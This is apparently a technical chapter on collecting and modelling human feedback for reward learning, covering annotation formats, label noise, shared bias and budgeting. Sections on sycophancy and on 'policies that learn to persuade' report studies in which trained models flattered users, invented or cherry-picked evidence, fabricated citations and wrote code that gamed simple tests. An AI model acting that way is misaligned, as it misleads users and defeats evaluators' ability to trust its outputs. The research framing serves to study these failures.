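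The researchers averaged the three annotators' discs into a map of faults but used a majority vote for the words. If only one annotator notices a sixth finger, the map still shows it at a third of full strength, whereas if only one notices that the image gets the word "three" wrong, that label is discarded. The researchers trained a model to predict such maps for new images and used them to choose which regions a generator should redraw, though someone still has to check that the redrawn regions are better.

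People can also check errors that AI models have marked, instead of marking them themselves. For *Mismatch Quest* (2023), AI models described mismatches between images and text and marked them on the images. Three crowd workers then judged whether each part of this feedback was correct, and all three agreed in 66% of cases. Checking is presumably faster than searching an image for errors, but people could miss faults that the AI models overlooked.

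A correction adds the right answer to the place of the error. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked annotators to rewrite false statements in AI-written descriptions of images. They collected 1,400 corrected answers, with an average of 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. The corrected answer became the preferred output in a version of DPO that gives more weight to the changed words:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in \text{unchanged}} \log p_i + \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{corrected}} \log p_i\Big]$$

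Here $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to word $i$, and $N$ is the number of unchanged words plus $\gamma$ times the number of corrected ones. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 5, so if 6 of 60 words are corrections, they make up 36% of the total weight instead of 10%.

The paper's headline result, a 34.8% reduction in hallucinations, refers to answers that mention objects wrongly, which fell from 33.6% to 21.9% of answers on a test of 146 questions. Answers with any kind of hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, but training only on an existing set of questions about images, without the corrections, produced about half of that improvement. That training did not reduce object errors, so the corrections seem to account for that reduction. The extra weight on corrected words made little difference, since the overall rate without it was 57.5%, or about three more answers.

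Trained on 200 corrections, the model hallucinated about as often as one trained on roughly ten times as many ranking labels. One correction can therefore improve a model more than one ranking label, but Yu and colleagues do not report how long a correction took. If it took ten times as long as a ranking label, using corrections would save no annotation time.

### When the extra detail repays the effort

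Only some of these studies measured agreement or time:

| Study | Task | Agreement | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Mark errors in one answer | Irrelevance 83%, falsehood 92%, completeness 85%; low on exact boundaries | About 6 minutes, the same as comparing four answers |
| *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | Mark two answers and compare them | Kappa of 0.47 on the comparison; negligible on exact phrases | 455 seconds, against 419 for only comparing |
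| *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* | Mark an image and its prompt, and give four scores | Reported only for the scores | Not reported |
| Yu and colleagues | Correct a description | Not reported | Not reported |

Wu and colleagues' percentages include agreement by chance. Judging by how often workers found each error overall, 83% agreement on irrelevance corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.66, and 85% on completeness to about 0.60. These are good values for judgements of text. People may mark different words in the same bad sentence, so a developer should score whole sentences instead of exact phrases.

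The instructions determine what an unmarked sentence means. Wu and colleagues told workers to mark every error, so a developer can treat unmarked sentences as acceptable. The annotators in the 2025 study marked only what they wanted to, so they may have left out faults they would have acknowledged if someone had pointed them out.

Marking added only 9% to the time in that study, whereas people in the experiment by Koppol, Admoni and Simmons found marking the slowest and most demanding form. The difference probably comes from how long the judgement takes without marking. Someone who compares two long answers has to read both closely, so marking phrases adds little time. A caption takes seconds to judge, so marking takes up most of the time. Thoroughness also matters. The professional translators had to find and classify every error, so marking took them more work than comparing.

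People took about 11 seconds to compare a pair of images. If marking faults added 20 seconds, the same budget would buy about a third as many judgements. That could be worthwhile for faults such as a malformed hand or an extra boat, which many overall votes would not reflect. It would probably not be worthwhile for general beauty, because there may be no single place to mark.

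## How annotators' errors change the learned reward and the trained model

Some annotation errors are random, such as misclicks. Another annotator probably wouldn't repeat them, so they mostly weaken the learned reward. Other errors come from a bias that many annotators share, such as preferring the longer of two answers even when it is worse. Because a shared bias always favours the same kind of output, it makes the learned reward favour the wrong thing, such as length over quality.

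### Random errors shrink the gaps

The Bradley–Terry model already expects annotators to pick the worse output fairly often on close pairs. Suppose that each recorded answer also has a chance $e$ of being the wrong way round, however far apart the outputs are. If people prefer A to B with probability $p$, the record shows A with probability

$$q = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If the true reward gap between two outputs is 2, annotators prefer the higher-reward output with probability $p = 0.88$ before any labels are flipped. When 16% of labels are flipped, the probability that the recorded label favors that output is $q = 0.16 + 0.68 \times 0.88$, or about 0.76. The reward model learns the gap that fits the recorded labels, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which is about 1.15.

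| True gap | People who prefer A | Records that show A | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 58% | 0.34 |
| 1 | 73% | 66% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 88% | 76% | 1.15 |
| 4 | 98% | 83% | 1.57 |

As long as the flip rate $e$ is below 50%, the better output still wins most of the time, so the order stays the same, but the margin is smaller. For close pairs, the collector needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to be equally sure of the order, which is 2.2 times as many when $e$ is 16%.

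In the table, large gaps shrink by a larger factor than small ones. With this flip rate no learned gap can exceed 1.66, so the reward model distinguishes poorly between serious and moderate faults. Shrinking every gap by the same factor would do little harm, because the developer could reduce the penalty $\tau$ by that factor and get the same policy.

### Shared bias looks like quality

Take the two answers about tying up a dinghy. Suppose B is better by 0.5, but A's extra length makes it seem better by 1 than it is. Annotators then see A as ahead by 0.5, and 62% of them choose it. If this happens across the dataset, the reward that best fits the answers is

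$$\hat r = \text{quality} + b \times \text{length}$$

where $b$ is the strength of the bias. Nothing in the comparisons shows that the second term is a mistake. More comparisons measure $b$ more precisely without making it any smaller, and pooling votes makes matters worse. A single vote favours the wrong answer 62% of the time, a majority of five does so 72% of the time and a majority of fifteen 84%. Prettier frames in a video can have the same effect as extra length in a text.

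Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a bias enters the reward. They compared answers that agree with a user's false belief with answers that correct it. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average learned reward is higher for agreement exactly when the average log-odds of choosing agreement are positive. Agreement can therefore win most of the comparisons and still have the lower average reward. For example, if it wins 55% of the votes in nine pairs and 5% in a tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.11, and the reward slightly favours correction.

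Training then amplifies whatever tilt the reward has. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\tau}$$

A moderate bias among annotators can make the trained model agree with a false belief almost every time. Suppose the starting model agrees with the belief 20% of the time and every agreeing answer gets a reward 1 point higher than every correction, which corresponds to 73% of annotators preferring agreement. After training, the model agrees 40% of the time if $\tau$ is 1, 65% if it is 0.5 and 93% if it is 0.25.

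To test how often reward models favor agreement with a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues added a wrong belief, such as a user's hesitant guess, to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. Some of the bias toward agreement may come from reward models that can't reliably identify the right answer, rather than from the annotators.

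The researchers also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when people judge answers to their own prompts, since someone with a misconception will tend to favour an answer that repeats it. If they are right, datasets built from users' own prompts need independent annotators for factual questions.

### Swapped choices and flipped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) ran one experiment on how firmly annotators hold their preferences and another on how wrong labels affect a reward model.

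In the first experiment, 50 crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of short chatbot replies. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen reply on its own and asked for a reason. In four of the 20 trials, this page instead showed the rejected reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed (95% confidence interval 86% to 94%). Among the unnoticed swaps, the workers' reasons fitted the substituted reply in 42 cases and the reply they had chosen in 69, and were too vague to match to either in 71.

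This 91% doesn't measure how many of the workers' choices were wrong, because they had made their real choices before each swap. Some workers also noticed swaps without objecting. Nine who reported none of their swaps described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The experiment does show that a written reason, collected later, is weak evidence that an annotator had a firm preference. Workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which is better evidence of natural inconsistency, although close pairs and differences in taste also lower that figure.

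AI judges had a different weakness. Wu falsely told fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 that they had chosen the reply they had rejected, and nine almost always corrected the mistake. But when Wu correctly named a model's choice and then pressed it to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

For the second experiment, Wu reversed some of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained two reward models on the result, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The average gap between the preferred and rejected replies halved at a flip rate of 16% for the small model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in the right order, hardly moved. These are the small model's results:

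| Labels flipped | Loss of accuracy | Pairs ordered differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

The derivation above explains most of this. Accuracy depends only on which of two scores is higher. Random flips preserve that order on average, but they shrink the gap between the scores even at low flip rates. The formula predicts that small gaps halve at a flip rate of 25% and large gaps at a lower rate, so the small model's halfway point of 16% is plausible and the larger model's 33% is higher than expected. But neither model fits its labels perfectly, and both halfway points come from a curve through only five flip rates.

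The flips also raised the correlation between a reply's length and its score, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Random errors can therefore leave a reward model relying more on simple features such as length, even when the errors are unrelated to length.

The effect of wrong labels depended heavily on which pairs were mislabeled. When Wu flipped the 30% of labels on the closest pairs, both reward models lost nearly all of their signal, and the small one ordered 40% of test pairs differently. Flipping the 30% on the clearest pairs left most of the signal and changed the order of 23%. Wu attributes this to the models learning mostly from close pairs. That seems incomplete, because a reversed label on a clear pair also pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction. The experiment is also harsher than real annotation because it reversed every label in the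 group, whereas annotators who guess on close pairs get about half of them right.

Wu also tested how well the reward models could choose between replies. A language model wrote 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, each reward model picked the reply it scored highest, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks. The benefit over a random reply shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Yet every reward model's own score for its picks kept rising as it chose from more replies, because the best of 64 scores cannot be lower than the best of the first 32. A developer who tracks only that score therefore cannot tell whether the replies are getting better.

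Large labelling errors can go unnoticed. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. The bug was found only through manual inspection, months after the dataset's release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### Policies that learn to persuade

If annotators cannot check an answer, the policy can earn reward by making wrong answers more convincing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) gives the example of invented references, which make an answer look sourced unless somebody checks them. Collectors skip this check because it is expensive.

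In the best-known test, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one language model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. After training, evaluators approved the answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often and the programs 14 points more often, but correctness barely improved. With a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 47% to 70%. The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The programming model, whose reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, learned to write code that passed simple tests but was harder to read.

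In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the earlier paper's code. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples did not contain enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model's input did not include the story. As a result, the policy could only learn to persuade, not to answer correctly.

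They then repeated the training for the Chatbot Arena reward with a newer language model, full stories for both the policy and the reward model, and some other changes. Correct answers rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but again shortened the policy's stories and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real annotators often can't check everything either.

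The 2024 figures are therefore poor estimates of the effects of ordinary RLHF. But together, the two sets of results suggest that persuasion becomes a problem when neither the policy nor the reward model can distinguish true answers from false ones. Anyone collecting feedback can reduce this risk by giving annotators the source material and time to use it, and by giving the reward model the same material.

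Chandna and colleagues acknowledge the general risk, noting that models in public use have learned to mislead people through training on users' feedback. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a related failure in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering.

### Videos that hardly move

Video models can avoid faults most easily by generating little movement. *DenseDPO* (2025) reports that annotators tend to prefer slow clips without visible faults to lively clips with some. Each choice may be reasonable, but across a dataset stillness predicts which clip annotators prefer, and a reward model can learn it as a shortcut. The researchers tested this by repeating a single frame to make frozen clips. VisionReward, the checklist model described earlier, clearly preferred the frozen clips to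 the original videos.

*McSc* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can affect a video generator. An earlier preference-training method lowered VideoCrafter2's score for the amount of motion on VBench, an automatic benchmark, from 42.5 to 32.6. The overall VBench score rose from 80.4 to 81.9, so it did not reveal the loss of motion.

Their own method changes how much each clip in a pair counts:

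$$w_{\text{win}} = 0.5 + \sigma(m_{\text{win}} - m_{\text{lose}}), \qquad w_{\text{lose}} = 2 - w_{\text{win}}$$

Here $m$ is a clip's combined score for object and camera movement. If the preferred clip scores 2 points lower for movement, its weight falls to 0.62, so the generator learns less from it. After training with these weights, the motion score was 43.3 and the overall score 84.0.

It is unclear how much of this recovery came from the weights. The two methods also used different preference labels, both from automatic scoring, so better labels may explain part of it. As an odd side effect, the formula raises a lively clip's weight to 1.38 when it loses to a still one, so training pushes the generator away from the lively clip more strongly. *DenseDPO* offers a simpler remedy by comparing clips with similar amounts of motion, so that stillness can't decide the winner. The generator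 trained this way produced more movement than one trained on ordinary pairs.

### When the typical verdict hides the average

Comparisons can mislead even when annotators are unbiased and never misclick, because each comparison records which output won but not by how much. In an example from Casper and colleagues, annotators compare two kinds of output, A and B. They always see A as worth 1. They see B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its value and treat it as worth 0 in the other 60%.

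| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Median value to annotators | 1 | 0 |
| Average value to annotators | 1 | 4 |
| Comparisons won | 60% | 40% |

Suppose annotators compare two answers to a question about a dinghy. A is a plain answer that everyone finds acceptable, and B includes an unusual safety tip that only experienced sailors recognise as valuable. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and the policy learns to produce A. If B's average rating is 3 points higher, a reward model fitted to the ratings with squared error would favour B by 3 points.

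When annotators truly differ, a simple choice between two outputs doesn't record how strongly each person prefers one. If 60% slightly prefer one style and 40% strongly prefer another, the learned reward favors the majority's style. Asking annotators how much better their choice is can recover some of this information, provided that they use the answer options in the same way.

### Several labels for each item

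The most familiar fix, asking more people, reduces random errors but can make a shared bias worse, as the dinghy example shows.

As with images, the rule for combining answers matters. For *MotionInsight* (2026), three annotators judged the motion of an object in each generated video and ticked the causes of any fault from a list of twelve. The researchers averaged the scores but kept a cause only if all three had ticked it. Requiring all three to agree removes most false alarms, but it also removes real faults. If each annotator independently notices a fault 70% of the time, all three notice it only 34% of the time, while at least two notice it 78% of the time.

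### Losses that allow for flipped labels

If the developer knows the flip rate, the loss can undo its average effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a version for DPO. Let $L_{\text{label}}$ be the ordinary loss with the label as recorded and $L_{\text{reverse}}$ the loss with the label reversed. The corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,L_{\text{label}} - e\,L_{\text{reverse}}}{1-2e}$$

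A share $1-e$ of the labels are right and a share $e$ are reversed. When the loss is averaged over both kinds of label, the terms for the wrong order cancel, and the coefficients of the terms for the right order add up to $(1-e)^2 - e^2$, which equals $1-2e$. Dividing by $1-2e$ therefore gives exactly the loss from clean labels. At a flip rate of 50% the formula divides by zero, because the labels then carry no information about which order is right.

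The guide puts most real flip rates between 5% and 20%, but a collector has to measure the rate for each project. Repeating items will overestimate it, because people also change their answers on close pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model already allows for those changes. Pairs with a known and obvious winner give a better estimate. As a simpler correction, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

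Assuming the same error rate for every pair is also unrealistic. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair from its content and the relation between its two responses. This fits the evidence that some pairs are harder to judge than others, but it makes it easier for the model to treat an unusual preference as a mistake.

These losses can make a shared bias stronger. In the dinghy example, 62% of annotators chose the longer, worse answer, and an ordinary reward model would score it 0.5 higher than the other answer. A developer who assumed that 16% of these labels were flipped would conclude that 68% of people really preferred it, and the difference in scores would grow to 0.75.

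### Modelling each annotator

Instead of one consistency for everybody, the developer can estimate a value $\beta_i$ for each annotator:

$$P_i(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

Erratic annotators then count for less, as in Li and Bampis's method for ratings, so the developer doesn't have to drop them. Ghafouri and colleagues found that dropping inconsistent annotators can change the majority verdict.

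If annotators want different things, the developer can fit a separate reward for each person or group, using some of the methods that Casper and colleagues list. They also cite a proof that nobody can recover a mixture of several rewards from comparisons alone, so the collector has to record who gave each answer. As with ratings, annotators need to judge some of the same items. The developer must still decide whose preferences the policy should follow, and a bias that all annotators share will appear in every fitted reward.

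Removing a bias that annotators share requires outside knowledge of the bias. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief, with the penalty just large enough that training does not make agreement more common. They prove that this changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they have not tested it in training. The method also needs a detector for agreement and a way to know which beliefs are false, and a policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

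### Treating two passing videos as tied

Lian and colleagues, who found pass/fail labels more reliable than comparisons for video, also changed the reward model's loss. When a reward model learns only that passed videos should score higher than failed ones, nothing limits how it ranks the passed videos. It may give a few of them very high scores for some irrelevant feature, and training will then push the policy to produce that feature.

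Their loss therefore also uses pairs in which both videos passed:

$$-\mu \log \sigma(\Delta r) - (1-\mu)\log \sigma(-\Delta r)$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two videos' scores. The target $\mu$ is 1 when a passed video is compared with a failed one, which gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and 0.5 when both passed. For two passed videos, the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when their scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when the scores are 2 points apart. The researchers did not treat two failed videos as tied, because one may be far worse than the other.

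They compared three sets of training pairs, using each reward model to train the same video generator:

| Pairs used | Reward model accuracy | Human figures (VBench-2.0) | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed with failed | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| The same, plus ties between passes and between failures | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.07 |
| The same, plus ties between passes only | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |

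The generator had scored 0.843 and −0.10 before training. As in Wu's experiment, the accuracy of the reward models was a poor predictor of how differently they would perform. Both measures of the videos are automatic, so viewers might not see the same improvement.

The loss suits only some criteria, so Lian and colleagues advise checking whether two outputs that both pass a criterion are equal in quality or differ only negligibly. "The clip ends with a finished bowline" meets this test, but "The movement looks natural" probably does not. One passing clip can look much more natural than another, and treating them as tied would train the reward model to ignore the difference.

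The loss discourages the reward model from scoring a still clip far above one with more movement when both pass, but a still clip has fewer chances to fail. A policy could therefore still earn more reward by generating clips with less movement, unless the collector also asks annotators whether the clip contains the movement that the prompt requested.

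## Choosing and combining forms of feedback within a budget

No form of feedback does best with every medium and question, so collectors have to find out which one works on their own material. For videos of a bowline being tied, a collector could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the quality wanted, in words that an annotator can apply. "The clip ends with a finished bowline" suits a pass/fail label, while "the movement looks natural" suits a comparison.
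2. Run a small pilot in which the same annotators use two forms on the same videos. Half of them should start with each form.
3. Measure the seconds per answer, the agreement between annotators and the errors on known-answer items.
4. Calculate what each form would deliver for the whole budget, then choose one or combine them.
5. Keep repeated and known-answer items in the main run, perhaps one in ten, because annotators' standards can drift.
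6. Have people judge fresh outputs from the trained policy, and check how often the reward model agrees with them.

A pilot measures only some of what makes feedback good. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies forms of feedback on nine dimensions, including the annotator's intent, the number of possible answers and how much behaviour an answer covers. It also lists seven qualities of feedback: expressiveness, ease, definiteness, independence from context, precision, lack of bias and informativeness. The time and agreement measured in a pilot relate mainly to ease and precision. To learn about expressiveness, the collector can ask annotators after the pilot whether they noticed faults they had no way to report.

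### One hundred hours of annotation

Suppose a collector has 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, and wants three answers for each item. The times and error rates in this table are invented:

| | Pass/fail labels | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 20 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Error rate of one answer | 15% | 25% |
| Answers in 100 hours | 18,000 | 9,000 |
| Items with three answers | 6,000 videos | 3,000 pairs |
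| Error rate of the majority | 6% | 16% |

The last row assumes that the three annotators make mistakes independently, each with error rate $e$. The majority is wrong when at least two of them are wrong, which has probability $3e^2(1-e) + e^3$.

Pass/fail labels cannot rank two videos that both pass or both fail, although they look better on every row. If 60% of the videos pass, the labels can rank 48% of random pairs, those with one pass and one failure. Once the policy has improved and 90% of its videos pass, they can rank only 18%.

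Adding votes does not remove errors that annotators share. Suppose each annotator mislabels 15% of the videos. If their errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong about 6% of the time. Now suppose that 10% of the videos show a knot that every annotator mistakes for a bowline, and that each annotator independently misjudges about 5.6% of the rest. Each annotator's error rate is still 15%, but the majority of three is wrong about 11% of the time, and no number of extra votes would bring that below 10%.

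The two error rates also count mistakes that differ in seriousness. Choosing the slightly worse of two similar clips does little harm, and the Bradley–Terry model allows for it. Passing a clip with an unfinished knot could train the reward model to accept a serious fault.

Collecting three answers per item may not be the best use of the time. If errors are random and each label has probability $e$ of being wrong, $n$ labels are worth roughly $(1-2e)^2 n$ perfect ones. With $e = 0.15$, 18,000 videos with one label each are worth about 8,800 perfect labels, while 6,000 videos labeled by majority vote of three are worth about 4,600. The collector could label most videos once and a random tenth three times, to keep measuring agreement.

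Combining pass/fail labels with comparisons avoids the main weakness of using the labels alone. With 100 hours, annotators could spend fifty giving 9,000 videos one label each and the other fifty making 4,500 comparisons between videos that passed.

### Joining the answers in one reward

The developer can fit one reward model to both kinds of answer by giving the labels a logistic rule of their own:

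$$P(\text{pass}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - t\big)$$

Here $t$ is the reward at which a video has an even chance of passing. Training minimises the negative log-probability of all the answers, using this rule for labels and the Bradley–Terry model for comparisons. The labels show which videos are good enough, and the comparisons order those above the threshold. Zhao and colleagues similarly used ratings of Chinese paintings to anchor a scale fitted to comparisons.

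This sum trusts both forms equally, although annotators may be much more consistent with one of them. The choice rule allows for this if each form $f$ has its own consistency, $\beta_f$:

$$-\sum_f \sum_i \log P(c_i \mid C_i, r, \beta_f)$$

Ghosal and colleagues used known rewards and set each $\beta$ to the value that makes people's answers most probable. If two routes differ by 2 in the known reward and people choose the better one 88% of the time, $\beta$ is $\ln(0.88/0.12)/2$, or about 1. If they choose it only 60% of the time, $\beta$ is about 0.2. In the simulations, 20 answers per form of feedback (five for each of four known rewards) were enough for a useful estimate.

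Developers cannot easily give someone a known reward for natural movement. But to combine two forms of feedback, they need only the ratio of the forms' $\beta$ values, because doubling both values and halving the reward leaves the predicted answers unchanged. They can estimate that ratio with a pilot that collects both forms of feedback on the same videos.

The $\beta$ values also affect which form of feedback to ask for next. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person with a $\beta$ of 10 for comparisons and 0.1 for demonstrations. A system that assumed 1 for both misjudged which questions would be informative, and correcting the values used to choose questions greatly improved the learned reward. In the study with seven people, measuring $\beta$ helped most when the system could choose between demonstrations and comparisons.

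These results are evidence against a common rule of thumb, which is to always start with demonstrations and refine with comparisons. But Ghosal and colleagues did not include the time or effort each answer takes, so a collector with a fixed budget should compare how much information each form of feedback provides per minute.

### Six forms in simulation

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (ICLR 2025) reports the broadest experiment on combining forms of feedback. It covered ten simulated tasks: six with bodies that walk, run, hop or swim, one with a robot arm and three with cars. The six forms were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and descriptive preferences. A description gives a score to a typical combination of situation and action, and a descriptive preference compares two such combinations.

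The researchers simulated all the feedback. They calculated most of the answers from each task's true reward and took demonstrations and corrections from agents they had already trained. Each dataset had about 10,000 answers of one form, far more than most robot studies collect from people. The researchers also removed some of the hardest cases by leaving out pairs of clips with almost equal rewards and keeping a correction only if it improved on the original.

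The researchers trained a separate reward model on each form of feedback, then used each model to train agents. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, but demonstrations did best for the swimming body. When the researchers added random noise, reward models trained on descriptions stayed closest to the true reward, while those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy. Comparisons held up relatively well with fewer answers, but that test may have been unfair to ratings and descriptions because the researchers had used the full datasets to set the rating bands and group the situations.

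Descriptions may not work as well when people give them as they did in simulation. The simulated descriptions were averages of the true reward over groups of similar moments. A person would have to understand what an abstract combination of joint positions and forces represents before scoring it.

To combine the forms, the researchers put the six reward models' predictions on a common scale and averaged them. In a second version, each prediction counted in inverse proportion to its uncertainty $\sigma_f$:

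$$\hat r = \frac{\sum_f \hat r_f / \sigma_f}{\sum_f 1/\sigma_f}$$

If one form of feedback predicts a reward of 1 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and another predicts −0.5 with an uncertainty of 1, the combined prediction is 0.75. For the running robot HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single form. For the two-legged Walker2d, it did no better than the average single form, and sometimes worse.

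Adding every available form of feedback can make the learned reward worse. In an early experiment on an older version of HalfCheetah, every pair of forms that excluded corrections did better than either form alone, but including corrections, the weakest form in that experiment, lowered the results. The uncertainty weights offer limited protection because they measure how much the parts of one reward model disagree. If a form is consistently biased, the parts could agree on a wrong prediction.

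The experiment also supports the last step of the procedure. A reward model's correlation with the true reward did not reliably predict how well the agent performed. The humanoid came close to expert performance with rewards that correlated only weakly with the true reward, while the four-legged Ant did poorly despite a strong correlation.

### Choosing the next question

A system can choose the question it should learn most from, instead of drawing pairs at random. Like pairs chosen because reward models disagree, these questions can be too hard to answer. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a robot whose only information is that its user wants a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. To halve the range of possibilities, it asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. They also prove that showing the same clip twice counts as one of the best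 possible questions under volume removal, a popular method of choosing questions.

Their alternative is to maximise information gain:

$$\underbrace{H(\text{answer})}_{\text{system's uncertainty}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_r\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\big]}_{\text{person's uncertainty}}$$

$H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit when two answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to two rewards. If the clips are identical, the person picks at random under both rewards, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If the person would choose clip A 95% of the time under one reward and 5% under the other, the system still can't predict the answer, but the person finds the choice easy, so the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

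Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot, asking each person 15 questions from each method per task. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The information-gain method can subtract a penalty from each question's gain and stop when no remaining question's gain exceeds its penalty. To set the penalty, the collector has to decide how many seconds of annotation one bit of information is worth.

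The calculation depends on a good model of how people choose, and the study used rewards with only a few features. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still builds on information gain, which requires averaging over a sample of plausible reward models.

The benefits are less certain for language models. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 models answer each prompt, chose two of the answers by various methods, and had an AI judge pick the better one. The table shows gains over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

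| Pair chosen for each prompt | Gain of the trained policy | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain preference | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The policy learned least from the most uncertain pairs. For the reward model, the difference between those pairs and random ones was too small to be meaningful. A policy trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large gaps was better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs, although the reward model needed about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the full original dataset.

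*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage in choosing pairs over picking them at random. Its method also favoured pairs with large predicted gaps between the answers. The results may differ because both answers came from the policy in training, whereas Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model's answer with a weak one's. Choosing pairs made each round of training take about 20 times as long, though it did protect one small model from collapses in ability. Oh, Lee and colleagues tested one method on models with at most 7 billion parameters, again using AI judges.

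A collector can include random pairs in the pilot to see whether choosing pairs helps, and should keep a random set for testing in any case. Liu and colleagues note in their statistical review of RLHF that a system can also choose which annotator to ask. For the dinghy answers, asking a sailor would probably help more than choosing a more informative pair.

### AI models as annotators

AI models can label far more items than people can, but how well they match human judgement depends on the medium and the question. In 2024, Wu, Huang and colleagues tested several models on video for *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback* and found that the best, GPT-4V, matched human judgements 69.65% of the time. They considered GPT-4V reliable because other papers had reported about 70% agreement between people. But their test covered only how well a video fitted its prompt, and the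 other papers had measured agreement on different material.

GPT-4V then scored 54,000 videos to create VideoPrefer, a dataset of 135,000 preferences. A reward model trained on it correctly predicted people's choices in three other datasets 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 65.8% for one trained on human labels. AI labels were a workable substitute for human ones, although both models were wrong about a third of the time.

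Newer figures show where AI annotators still perform poorly. *FIRM-Video* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI scores with human experts' ratings of 250 videos on a five-point scale. The table gives the average error in points, with the share of exact matches in brackets.

| Quality | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | FIRM-Video-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the prompt | 0.62 (50%) | 0.77 (40%) | 0.65 (50%) |
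| Picture quality | 0.95 (34%) | 1.44 (21%) | 0.82 (36%) |
| Plausible objects and motion | 1.66 (20%) | 1.27 (28%) | 0.86 (40%) |

GPT-5's plausibility ratings had an average error of 1.66, which is very poor. Answering 3 every time would give an average error of 1.2 if the experts' ratings were evenly spread. GPT-5's scores still had a rank correlation of 0.49 with the experts', so it could partly order the videos, and some of the error probably came from scoring too high or too low overall.

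FIRM-Video-8B, a much smaller model, learned from scores that AI systems produced with checklists. To score plausibility, one model listed the objects and actions in a video without seeing the prompt, another wrote questions about each, and a third answered the questions from the frames. Training on these scores reduced FIRM-Video-8B's plausibility error from 1.79 to 0.86. Narrow questions seem to help AI annotators as well as people.

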